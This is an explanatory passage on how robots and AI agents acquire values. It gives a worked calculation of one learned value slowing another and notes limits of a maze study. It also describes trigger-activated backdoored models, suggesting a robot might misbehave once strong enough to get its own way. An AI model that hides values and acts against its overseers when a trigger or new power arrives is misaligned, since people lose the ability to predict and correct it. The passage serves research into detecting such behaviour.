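A simplified calculation shows how one learned value can slow the learning of another. Suppose an object's score, s, is the sum of a value for its shape and a value for its colour, and the agent goes to the object with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). Training changes each value at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). If both values start at 0, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the shape's value is already 3 and the colour's is still 0, p is about 0.95 and p(1 − p) is about 0.045, so the colour gains value less than a fifth as fast. Similarly, a robot that already values approval might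 learn little about valuing honesty, because the approval it earns by being honest is reason enough to behave well.

The study doesn't show that good values persist as an agent develops. In the second stage, the maze contained only the new goal, so the 108 agents lost nothing by keeping their old preference. Their bodies and abilities also stayed the same. A harder test would reward the agent for abandoning what it first learned to value, give it a stronger body at the same time, and measure its choices again at every stage. Brown and Young have also developed a method that uses a few hidden variables to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. If it worked for developing robots, researchers could investigate whenever a robot's choices differed from the prediction.

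Repeated tests can still miss a value that affects behaviour only under special conditions. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a particular word, was in the request. For a robot, the trigger could be the first time it is strong enough to get its own way. Before giving a real robot that strength, researchers could test its trained controller in a stronger simulated body, as researchers did when they tested MIMo in mixed bodies.
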